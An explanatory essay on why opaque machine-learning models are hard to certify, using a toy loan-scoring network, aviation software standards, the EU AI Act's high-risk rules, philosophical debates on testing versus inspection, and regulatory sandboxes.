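# The black-box problem in AI certification: can testing in controlled environments stand in for inspecting a model?

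## What is the black-box problem, and why does it obstruct certification?

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets set requirements. Aircraft, lifts and many medical devices need some form of it before sale, and the engineers who give it rely heavily on inspecting the design, including drawings, calculations and the code of any software. Most modern artificial intelligence is hard to inspect this way. Developers build it by machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit a body of examples. Neither the developers nor an outside assessor can then read from those numbers why the system behaves as it does. The black-box problem is this difficulty of explaining a trained model's outputs, even with access to its code and numbers.

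The problem matters most where a model helps decide what happens to a person. The European Commission says on its overview page *AI Act* that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether a job applicant or someone claiming a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged. It gives this as one of the reasons for the European Union's main AI law. The Commission also lists credit scoring among the uses that the law treats as high-risk, and a loan-scoring model can be small enough to show where the difficulty comes from.

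### How training sets the weights

Suppose a lender wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. A programmer could write rules that assign points for debt and missed payments. Alternatively, the lender could use a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights.

A toy version needs only three facts about the applicant: yearly income in units of €100,000 (x₁), debts as a share of yearly income (x₂), and the number of payments missed in the past two years (x₃). Two intermediate units each take a weighted sum of these facts and replace any negative result with zero:

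h₁ = max(0, 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.6x₃ − 0.2)

The final step combines h₁ and h₂ into z = −1.0h₁ + 2.0h₂ − 0.5, then converts z into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The network's eleven weights, counting the constants, determine its output for any input.

Training starts from random weights and a file of past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. For each loan, the computer calculates p, compares it with what the borrower did, and works out which small change to each weight would have brought the estimate closer. Take a borrower with €40,000 a year, debts of half that and one missed payment. With the weights above, h₁ is 0.48, h₂ is 0.65 and p is 58 per cent. If this borrower repaid, the estimate was too high, and one step of gradient descent, the usual procedure, lowers the weight of 2.0 to about 1.96 and changes each of the other ten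 slightly (with a step size of 0.1). The computer repeats this many times over thousands of loans until the total error stops falling, and nobody chooses a weight or records a reason for one during the process.

With the network fixed at the values printed above, going from no missed payments to one raises the estimated risk for the applicant on €40,000 from 36 to 58 per cent, as one would expect. For an applicant on €150,000 with debts of a tenth of income, the same change *lowers* the estimate from 9 to 7 per cent. Nobody wrote a rule to treat high earners this way, and no single weight contains one. The effect comes from how the weights combine. A missed payment raises h₁, which lowers the risk estimate. It also raises the sum inside h₂, which would normally increase the estimate by more than h₁ lowers it, but for high earners that sum stays negative and h₂ stays at zero.

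An analyst can find this flaw with pencil and paper when the network has eleven weights, but larger networks are too big for that. A network with 50 facts per applicant and 200 intermediate units has 10,401 weights. As its units switch on and off, they can divide the possible applicants into as many as 10⁴⁷ regions, each with its own formula. Large language models have billions of weights. The weights also have no settled meanings that an analyst could look up. If the developers train the network again from a different random start, they will usually get different weights with much the same accuracy.

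No single engineer understands every line of an operating system, but engineers can still check it because they divide it into parts and give each part a stated job. They can then check each part against its job without keeping the rest in mind. Nobody assigned a job to h₁ or h₂, so engineers have nothing to check them against.

### Which kinds of opacity disclosure would cure

People call a system a black box for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, identified three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and form of what machine learning produces.

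The simplest reason a model can be a black box is secrecy. A lender may withhold its scoring network as a trade secret, or because applicants who knew the formula would game it. Giving an assessor access to the files, through a contract or a legal order, solves this problem completely without making them public.

Lack of expertise makes a model opaque to some people but not to others. A refused applicant who was sent the eleven weights would learn nothing from them, while a statistician would find the missed-payment flaw within an hour. Publishing the weights therefore does little to help the applicant unless someone competent examines them. The remedy is to hire and train assessors, which takes time and money but poses no problem in principle.

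Neither remedy removes the opacity that comes from a model's scale and form. Burrell traced this opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason about meaning. One of her examples was a network that reads handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 would mention loops and crossings, but the network's intermediate units did not break the task into pieces of that kind. The developer of such a network has full access to it and enough experts to study it, but still cannot give the reasons for its outputs.

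This limits what a transparency rule can achieve for certification. An order to hand over code and weights removes the first obstacle but not the last. Disclosure is still useful, because analysts need access to the weights to study them. Scale is also partly a choice. A lender can use a traditional scorecard, which adds fixed points for each fact and is simple enough for a bank clerk to follow. Lenders who choose a network usually do so because it predicts better, and they accept the black-box problem in exchange.

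### What an assessor may see

The extent of the black-box problem depends on how much access the developer gives the assessor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor examine the weights and the model's internal activity and run computations on them. Outside-the-box access covers sources other than the model itself, such as documents, training data, code and staff, and an assessor may have it with or without access to the model.

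In the loan example, different kinds of access lead to different discoveries. An assessor with black-box access could submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in missed payments. This would expose the flaw if some of the pairs had high incomes, but it wouldn't reveal the cause. An assessor with white-box access could use the weights to work out which applicants have the effect of missed payments reversed. Someone with the lender's loan file might notice that it held only a few high earners with missed payments, all of whom happened to repay, and suspect a problem before running any tests.

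Casper and colleagues found that auditors of the most advanced systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and they argue that this is not enough. White-box access allows stronger attacks, which are systematic searches for inputs that make the model fail. It also lets auditors interpret the model more closely and fine-tune it, or train it further, which can bring out abilities it does not normally show. They conclude that auditors should state their access and methods, because finding no problems is weaker evidence when the auditor could only query the model.

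*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Documents describe what developers intended or did, whereas outputs are evidence about the particular system under examination. Queries are also easy to repeat and work the same way whatever the model's internal structure. The paper claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only for the inputs the auditor submits and the version the developer supplies. With that restriction, the two papers are compatible, since an audit needs black-box access for direct evidence but may miss a great deal if it has nothing more.

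Terms for types of access are not yet standardized, so readers of audit reports should check how each report defines them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify them as "outside-the-box" access.

### Audit, certification and conformity assessment

An audit examines a system against stated criteria and need not end in approval. An auditor can report that a loan-scoring network treated men and women alike on 20,000 test applications, add that nobody examined applicants under 21, and stop there. To certify a system, an authorised body must approve it for its whole operational domain, which is the range of inputs and conditions in which it is meant to be used. The black-box problem therefore obstructs certification more than auditing, because an auditor can report honestly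 on partial knowledge, while a certificate also covers cases that no one has examined.

Conformity assessment is the EU's procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the law's requirements before sale or use. The AI Act's current text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a conformity assessment body as a third party that carries out testing, certification and inspection. It becomes a notified body once a member state has formally notified it under the Act. The provider (the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) is sometimes allowed to do the assessment itself and sign a declaration of conformity. That declaration is a legal commitment by the seller, not certification by a third party.

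### What inspectors check in ordinary software

Civil aviation has perhaps the most thorough example of certification by inspection. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, sets out an accepted way to show an aviation authority that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. Engineers first assess what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed. Under a companion guideline, ARP 4754, a function as critical as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, as Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box*. The software then receives a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The applicant must show that 71 objectives have been met for level A software, and 26 for level D.

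DO-178C requires evidence that people built the program correctly and checked it, rather than a measurement of its failure rate. Much of that evidence comes from reading. For instance, if the lender in the loan example wrote an ordinary program under aviation rules, one requirement might be to refer an application to a credit officer if debts exceed 40 per cent of income and the applicant has missed two or more payments.

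Engineers first refine this into low-level requirements, which must be precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They record which lines of code implement each requirement and which requirement each line comes from, and they must explain any line that doesn't come from one.

Reviewers then read the code to check that it does what the low-level requirements specify, for example that "exceed" has become "greater than" and not "greater than or equal to". They also check that the code is consistent and can be tested. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do much of this checking.

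Engineers next derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. While the tests run, a tool measures structural coverage, which is the record of which parts of the program they exercise. At level C the tests must reach every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both ways, and level A also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision affects the outcome on its own. The lender's rule has two conditions, so it needs three tests: an applicant who meets both, one who has only the high debts, and one who has only the missed payments. Coverage helps engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for. If the requirements-based tests never reach some of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

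Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. That claim is compatible with the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, in which the flight-control software pushed the aircraft's noses down as its requirements specified, acting on false readings from a single sensor. DO-178C-style inspection establishes that a program matches its requirements, but it is much less useful when the requirements are wrong, as they were in these accidents.

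### Where a learned model breaks the chain

A loan-scoring network has a top-level requirement like any other program, perhaps that its estimates of default must fall within a certain margin of the truth. But nobody writes the low-level requirements from which a programmer could produce the code. Instead, training sets the network's weights using a file of past loans, without anyone specifying what the network should do for a given applicant.

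The later checks can still go ahead, but they no longer show whether the network makes sound decisions. The code that runs the network consists of the four formulas above. A reviewer can trace it to a design document that says "compute a weighted sum" and confirm that it does so, but this would be equally true if different weights made the network disastrous. Structural coverage has the same weakness. It is complete once each intermediate unit has been both on and off, which takes only two applicants: the one earning €150,000 with no missed payments, and one earning €10,000 whose debts equal a year's income. The first applicant belongs to the group that the network misjudges, but the test does not reveal the error.

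Treating the weights as data instead would not solve the lender's problem. DO-178C allows for files of settings that engineers load separately from the program, and it has objectives for verifying them, but those objectives can be met only if someone can say what the correct values are. An engineer can check the fuel capacity in a settings file against the aircraft, but no independent fact makes 0.3 the right weight for missed payments in h₁, and other sets of weights would do about as well.

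To address this gap in aviation, EUROCAE has set up a working group on certifying neural networks in airborne systems, in coordination with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, according to Levy and Perl. Early efforts focused on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network has a stated property.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, has been in force since 1 August 2024, though much of it applies only later. It classes credit scoring and other sensitive uses as high-risk, and Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. The table summarizes these articles from Osborne Clarke's text, using the loan network as the example.

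| Article | What it requires | What it would mean for the loan network |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks; test before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance | A maximum rate of wrong refusals, chosen before testing begins |
| 10, data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible; a check for biases | Enough past loans from every kind of applicant, including high earners who missed payments |
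| 11, documentation | Technical documents that let authorities and notified bodies assess compliance | An account of the network, its training and its tests |
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs throughout the system's life | Records that help to trace what happened when scores go wrong |
| 13, transparency | Deployers (the organisations that use the system) can interpret its output and use it appropriately | Instructions on what a score of 58 per cent means and where scores are less reliable |
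| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | A credit officer with the power to set a score aside |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Appropriate levels of each, with accuracy declared in the instructions | A published error rate, and resistance to doctored applications |

None of this requires anyone to explain the weights. Article 13 comes closest, and lawmakers wrote it with the black-box problem in mind. *Recital 72*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, links the transparency duty to concerns about the opacity and complexity of certain systems. But the duty is to make the *output* interpretable to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13*, from the official consolidated text, requires the instructions to describe any technical capabilities for explaining an output only "where applicable".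 A lender could satisfy much of the article with a clear account of what the scores mean and how often they are wrong.

The refused applicant has a stronger claim on paper. Recital 171 of the Act (2024 text, Council of the EU) provides for a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation when a deployer bases a decision with serious effects mainly on the output of certain high-risk systems. The lender owes that explanation after the decision, and the duty provides no method for an assessor to establish beforehand that the network is sound.

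Levy and Perl object that neither the Act nor the other major frameworks state in numbers how much risk is acceptable or give a technical method for verifying it. They are right about the numbers, but they understate Article 9, which requires the provider to define thresholds before testing. The article doesn't specify the figures, so two providers of loan-scoring networks could set very different limits and each pass its own test. Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that a system performs "consistently" for its intended purpose, which for loan scoring is a claim about every future applicant. An assessor could support that claim for the written rule about debts and missed payments by reading the program, but for the network the assessor has documents, data and test results, whether these come from the provider's own laboratory or from a supervised trial in a regulatory sandbox.

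### Who carries out the assessment

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* sets out two routes. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. Under the other route, a notified body assesses both. Which route applies depends on the use. For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, a provider that has applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written to match the law) may choose between them. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, and no official common specifications fill the gap, a notified body must take part. All the other uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications, go through internal control alone. Credit scoring is among them.

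So the company that built the loan network would assess it. It has full access to the model and can ask the developers anything, which removes secrecy and, one hopes, lack of expertise as obstacles. Only the opacity of scale and form remains, and it is as hard for the provider to overcome as it would be for an outsider. Self-assessment adds a conflict of interest, but bringing in a notified body would not by itself make the weights readable. Article 43(6), as reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets the Commission extend the notified-body route to the other Annex III uses after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

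Even a notified body starts by reviewing documentation. Under Annex VII, which governs its work, it has access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. It may ask for white-box access to the trained model and its parameters only if that is necessary and other reasonable means of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.

When AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, the provider follows a separate path, using the assessment procedure in that product's own legislation and adding the AI Act's requirements to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that a manufacturer need not bring in a third party merely because the product contains a high-risk AI system. It also directly addresses the opacity that comes from lack of expertise by introducing codes that match notified bodies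 to the types of AI they are competent to assess, with separate entries for models that process structured data, such as loan records, and for generative AI.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them because, according to its recitals, technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the legislation in Annex I. The provider's duty to put a system through conformity assessment is postponed to the same dates. Machinery now has a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

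If the lender puts its network into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, this exemption depends on the design staying unchanged. Engineers can usually tell whether the design of a machine or a conventional program has changed. But retraining the lender's network on last year's loans may change every weight without changing any code, and neither the recital nor the amended article mentions retraining.

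## What is the argument that testing can replace some inspection?

An assessor who can learn little from the loan network's weights can still submit applications and see what comes out. The case for certifying a model on that basis runs as follows:

1. An authority should certify a system only if it has justified confidence in how the system will behave within its operational domain. (This is a standard, not a factual claim.)
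2. An assessor can observe how a system behaves without understanding why. (Empirical.)
3. A controlled test environment, such as a simulator or a supervised pilot, makes the observation safe and repeatable. (Empirical.)
4. So an assessor can assess an opaque model before anyone approves it.

Testing would replace only one part of inspection, the step in which a reviewer of conventional software reads the program to find out what it will do. Assessors would still read the documentation and examine the training data, and reviewers would still check the ordinary code around the network.

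A network's outputs are easy to observe, but it can be hard to tell whether they were right. A lender learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so its records can't show how many refusals were mistakes. A supervised pilot could provide evidence of those mistakes under controlled conditions. The lender would make small loans to a random sample of applicants whom the network would refuse, cap its total losses, and see who repaid.

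To justify approving a model as well as assessing it, the argument needs the further empirical premise that behaviour in the tests is a good guide to behaviour on inputs nobody tried. This premise would fail for the loan network if the testers happened to submit no high earners with missed payments. Whether it holds depends on the system and on how the testers chose their cases, and most of the serious objections to the argument are objections to this premise.

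### The argument from liability

A 2021 article by Jon Truby of Qatar University and several co-authors considers strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its system causes, even if it took every reasonable care. A developer with a black-box model and nowhere suitable to test it has little idea how much it might owe. According to *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the article, Truby and his co-authors believe strict liability would "essentially operate as an outright ban on development" for some of these developers.

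Truby and his co-authors propose pairing strict liability with a regulatory sandbox. Developers could use the sandbox, under regulators' supervision, to explore an idea, apply a system or check that the system complies with the law. The question of liability would arise only after successful testing. They concede that their model comes from financial technology and may need more research before regulators extend it across AI.

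"Ban" seems too strong a word. Manufacturers in the EU have faced liability without fault for defective products since the 1980s, and they insure against it. The exemption would also shift the cost of accidents during testing to the people harmed, without reducing it. EU lawmakers did not adopt it. Participants in the EU's sandboxes remain fully liable for damage to third parties during testing, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), and critics say this may deter developers from joining. Because the argument is about incentives, it gives governments a reason to provide somewhere to test but doesn't show that a model that passes is safe.

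### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors have long relied on treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although it is still uncertain why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these cases to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. He argued that structural engineers can justify a bridge from theory because they know the relevant causes almost completely. Medical knowledge has far more gaps, so a careful trial is often better evidence than the theory behind a treatment.

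In some of his examples, relying on theory led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show that it did not. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. When researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, the treated group developed more lung cancer than the control group, and the trial ended early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although some theory supported each of them.

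London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice", unless the simpler models have some benefit that makes up for their additional errors. But he attached conditions to the use of opaque models. Regulators should limit each system to tasks for which its accuracy has been validated, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Developers should look for where the system stops being reliable and compare it with current practice in prospective trials, which follow new patients instead of reusing old records. Someone has to keep checking the system after its release.

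The mastectomy case is a good argument for testing what theory recommends, but a weaker one for skipping inspection, because drug regulators examine a medicine's chemistry and inspect the factory as well as reviewing trials.

The comparison has other limits. Tablets made next year should have the same composition as those in the trial, but a lender may retrain its network every few months. A drug's effect usually changes gradually between the few doses a trial tests, whereas a network combines many facts about an applicant, and a small change in one of them can move the applicant into a region with a different formula. Pharmacologists can also draw on general biology when they don't know how a particular drug works. They know that the liver breaks down many drugs, so they can anticipate trouble in patients with liver disease even if the trial left those patients out. No comparable theory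 predicts what a credit network will do with applicants unlike those in the test.

Defenders of testing can answer some of this. A regulator can approve one frozen version of a network and require new tests for the next. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet, the error rate in the sample estimates the error rate in use, subject to statistical uncertainty, so the assessor needs no theory of how the network works. In one respect, models are easier to test than drugs, because an assessor can run the same network on a million past applications, repeat any of them exactly, and harm nobody. The problem remains when conditions in use differ from those in the test. Pharmacologists can then use biology to help predict a drug's effects, but assessors have little comparable theory for networks.

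### Computational reliabilism

London argued largely from examples. Some philosophers have tried to explain more generally when a person is justified in believing the output of a computation that nobody can check step by step.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, begin with computer simulations used in science. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who lacks access to all the steps that justify its result and cannot check them in a finite time. Most scientific computing is opaque to any human. A sceptic would conclude that scientists are not justified in believing the results.

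Their reply adapts process reliabilism, a theory of justification that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On Goldman's theory, a belief has justification if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones, and the believer doesn't have to understand the process. Goldman illustrated this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck. Durán and Formanek put a computer simulation in the place of the machine and call the result computational reliabilism:

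*If S believes p because of the simulation m, and m is reliable, then S's belief in p is justified.*

They add a comparison of probabilities, which we can write as

P(next results trustworthy | m is reliable) > P(next results trustworthy | past success was luck).

This inequality is almost certainly true but too weak for a certifier, who needs to know how large the probability on the left is, not just that it is higher than chance.

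The argument therefore depends almost entirely on how someone establishes that m is reliable. Under Goldman's theory, a person can rely on a process without showing that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and require researchers to have reasons for trusting a checking method. They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation strong because these rest on mathematics, and expert opinion rather weak by itself. Each source must itself be reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

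Some of these sources transfer from simulations to trained models better than others. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the equations scientists wrote down. Nobody wrote down equations for the loan network to solve, so verification has the same gap here that reviewers find under the aviation rules. Validation means comparing results with the real world, and it transfers well because a controlled test makes that comparison. In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models and check whether they give the same result. The lender could train ten networks and look for applicants for whom their outputs differ. But all ten would learn from the same loan file, with the same few high earners who missed payments, and could easily share the same mistake.

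Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medical AI. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and the staff have good reason to believe a given dose is right because the system has proved reliable. They give expert knowledge a larger role than the earlier paper did because medicine depends heavily on expert judgement. In a later chapter, Durán extended the theory beyond simulations and contrasted it with approaches that look for justification inside the algorithm.

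Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. In their abstract, they say that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later in the article they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable. If the later claim is right, certification will always need inspection as well as testing. In *Response to our reviewers*, they list the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency among their commentators' most prominent worries.

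### From theory to a pass mark

In *Beyond Explainability*, the law scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) turn the same idea into a policy proposal. They want regulators to make validation a central requirement, which means establishing that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They sort systems into four classes by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable, and they accept that a valid but opaque system may be the best choice when explaining it would cost too much or make it less accurate. Independent bodies would evaluate high-risk systems, with validation both before and after release. They say developers should still invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable, and that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity".

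Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel propose a narrower use of sandboxes than Truby does, recommending them for systems that are explainable but not yet validated. For opaque systems that produce unreliable outputs, they suggest audits and stress tests before release, and in some cases prohibition. This distinction is hard to apply because a regulator can quickly tell whether a system is opaque but has to test it thoroughly to find out whether its outputs are reliable. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave to future research the question of how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change.

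*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defines more precisely what passing a test would mean. The paper considers black-box access the minimum for any audit and compares it to crash-testing a car. It compares access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. It then treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Let f be the model and g(f) a measure of how far it exceeds a limit, so that f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For the loan network, g(f) might be the share of good borrowers it would refuse, minus a permitted 5 per cent.

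The assessor must choose whether to presume that the network complies and look for evidence that it doesn't, or presume that it doesn't comply and leave the provider to show that it does. Suppose the assessor runs the network on 20 past borrowers who repaid, and it would have accepted them all. If the assessor presumes compliance, the network passes, because the test produced no evidence against it. If the assessor presumes non-compliance, it fails, because a network that refuses exactly 5 per cent of good borrowers would still accept all 20 about 36 per cent of the time.

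*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open whether auditors should presume compliance or non-compliance, since the answer may vary with context. Certification should presume non-compliance, because a certificate states that a system meets the requirements, not just that nobody has shown otherwise. The choice also affects what providers disclose. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit, and the city's rules call for enough data to make it "statistically significant", but they don't specify the presumption. The paper points out that if auditors presume compliance, an employer has an incentive to release as little data as possible. If they presume non-compliance, a shortage of evidence counts against the employer.

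### Why not use a model that people can read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop trying to explain black-box models and instead build interpretable ones, whose workings a person can follow directly. She denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. With structured data, where each column has a plain meaning, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. If she is right about credit scoring, the lender could use a scorecard that the assessor can read, and it would not need tests as a substitute for inspection.

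A well-known case shows why reading a model can matter. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described how models that predicted deaths from pneumonia had learned to rate patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment helped. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues favoured a transparent model in which a doctor could see the entry for asthma and correct it. A test on further records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received intensive care too.

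London read the case differently, arguing that a model that predicts who will die *given normal care* should give asthmatic patients a low score, and that the mistake is using it for another decision. He proposed validating the model for the exact decision it would support and forbidding other uses. A prospective trial of sending low-scoring patients home would reveal the danger, but only by exposing patients to it. A doctor who could read the model would find the danger first, without putting anyone at risk. This is an advantage for Rudin's side, at least when the model is small enough to read and the reader knows what to look for.

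Durán and Jongsma reply that building interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of having AI at all. This assumes that interpretable models are less accurate, which Rudin disputes. The question has to be settled task by task, by comparing models on the same data. An interpretable model may well be as accurate as a neural network for loan applications. The choice is harder for photographs, speech and ordinary language, where the most accurate systems are large networks. Interpretable models also need testing. Anyone can read how many points a credit scorecard gives for missed payments, but showing that it gives too few requires data on repayments.

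Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the "lethal prejudice" charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build one, because a system can save lives only if clinicians use it. London's comparison of error rates leaves out whether clinicians will use the system. A trial can measure this if it records what doctors do with the system's advice as well as how often the advice is right.

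As a middle option between a scorecard and an unrestricted network, the lender could keep its network but constrain the training so that a missed payment can never lower the estimated risk. In the toy version, an assessor could confirm this from the signs of four weights, the two that link missed payments to the intermediate units and the two that link those units to the final sum. The assessor would then know that the constraint holds for every possible applicant, which no number of test cases could establish. Most of the network's other behaviour would still need testing.

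### Explanations added afterwards

Many developers try to avoid the choice by keeping the black box to make the decisions and adding an explanation. They usually do this by finding an interpretable function that closely approximates the black box's outputs, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, which reports on a paper by Boris Babic and colleagues.

An analyst might fit a simple scorecard to the loan network's outputs. Missed payments raise the estimated risk for most applicants, so the scorecard adds points for each missed payment, and overall it imitates the network well. But for the applicant on €150,000, the scorecard would indicate that a missed payment had raised the estimated risk when it had lowered it. An assessor who relied on this explanation would conclude that the network treats missed payments sensibly and overlook the flaw.

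People may also trust a system more because it comes with an explanation, even when the explanation is poor. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel cite earlier work on a "white box paradox", in which explanations increased trust in incorrect recommendations, and on a "halo effect", in which misleading explanations led people to follow advice without checking it.

Durán and Jongsma go further. They argue that an algorithm which explains a black box is itself opaque, so that it only moves the problem somewhere else. This overstates the case. A ten-line scorecard is not opaque. What the analyst doesn't know is whether it matches the network, and the analyst can find out by running both on the same applicants and counting disagreements. But that means an after-the-fact explanation is only as good as the tests behind it, and it inherits their blind spots. The finding therefore damages inspection as well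 as transparency. An assessor who reads such an explanation has not inspected the model, only an imitation of it. (Work on the weights themselves, of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend, is a different matter.)

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations only approximate a black box, but argues that they can still improve users' practical understanding of it, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. These benefits may hold for a doctor who sees many patients and can weigh the explanation against other evidence. For a certifier, though, the rare cases where the approximation fails may be the ones that matter for approval.

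### Does a tested model leave people without reasons?

Even a very reliable model might not give people enough information about their own cases. Suppose tests show that the loan network wrongly refuses 4 good borrowers in every 100. That rate doesn't tell a refused applicant whether she is one of the 4, or why the lender turned her down. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* acknowledges that a hypothesis test wouldn't necessarily reveal a mistake in a specific case, and that a black-box audit doesn't necessarily give a person harmed by an algorithm suitable recourse.

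Durán and Jongsma accept part of this. They think reliability justifies believing an output but not acting on it. They imagine an algorithm that warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may believe the warning and both put safety first, so deciding whether to treat or wait calls for deliberation, including about what the patient or family values. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. One point they take up is the gap between justified belief and justified action. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen makes the related complaint that accounts such as Durán and Formanek's deal with a machine's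 opacity but not with the question of agency, even though an algorithm, unlike a doctor, cannot be held accountable for bad advice.

One reply is that human decision-makers are no more transparent. Doctors use MRI scanners whose workings they could not fully explain, and remain responsible for how they use them. People also commonly accept explanations that doctors or officials give after the event, although these may be rationalisations. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but a loan officer who gives a poor reason can be questioned about it and can change the decision.

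Testing can also give applicants more information than its critics allow. The lender can run a refused applicant's file through the network again with one fact changed, which requires only black-box access. For the applicant on €40,000 with one missed payment, the estimate falls from 58 to 36 per cent if the missed payment is removed. She can use this accurate information about her case to challenge an error in her file. But it doesn't explain why the missed payment *should* count, or count so much. The lender could usually explain that, since people who miss payments are more likely to miss others. For the applicant on €150,000, however, the same method would show that a missed payment would have made the application look safer. That accurately describes how the network works, but no lender could defend it as a reason.

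## How does an AI regulatory sandbox work, and what is its report worth in law?

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) traces the idea to 2016, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises financial firms, opened a sandbox for companies with new products.

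A start-up with a payment app, for example, needed a licence before it could serve its first customer, and it had trouble raising money without customers. The FCA let such firms try their products on a limited number of real customers, usually for a few months. It could give a firm a restricted licence, explain how its rules applied to the product, waive some of those rules, or state in advance that it would take no enforcement action if the firm kept to the terms of the test.

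These tools deal with legal obstacles, and the FCA did not design them for opaque models. The EU has since written sandboxes into several laws. A 2025 paper from FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, calls the AI Act the most ambitious of these laws because it requires every member state to have a sandbox. An AI Act sandbox offers firms less relief than the British original because the authority has no general power to waive the Act's requirements. Participants mostly get help meeting those requirements and protection from fines.

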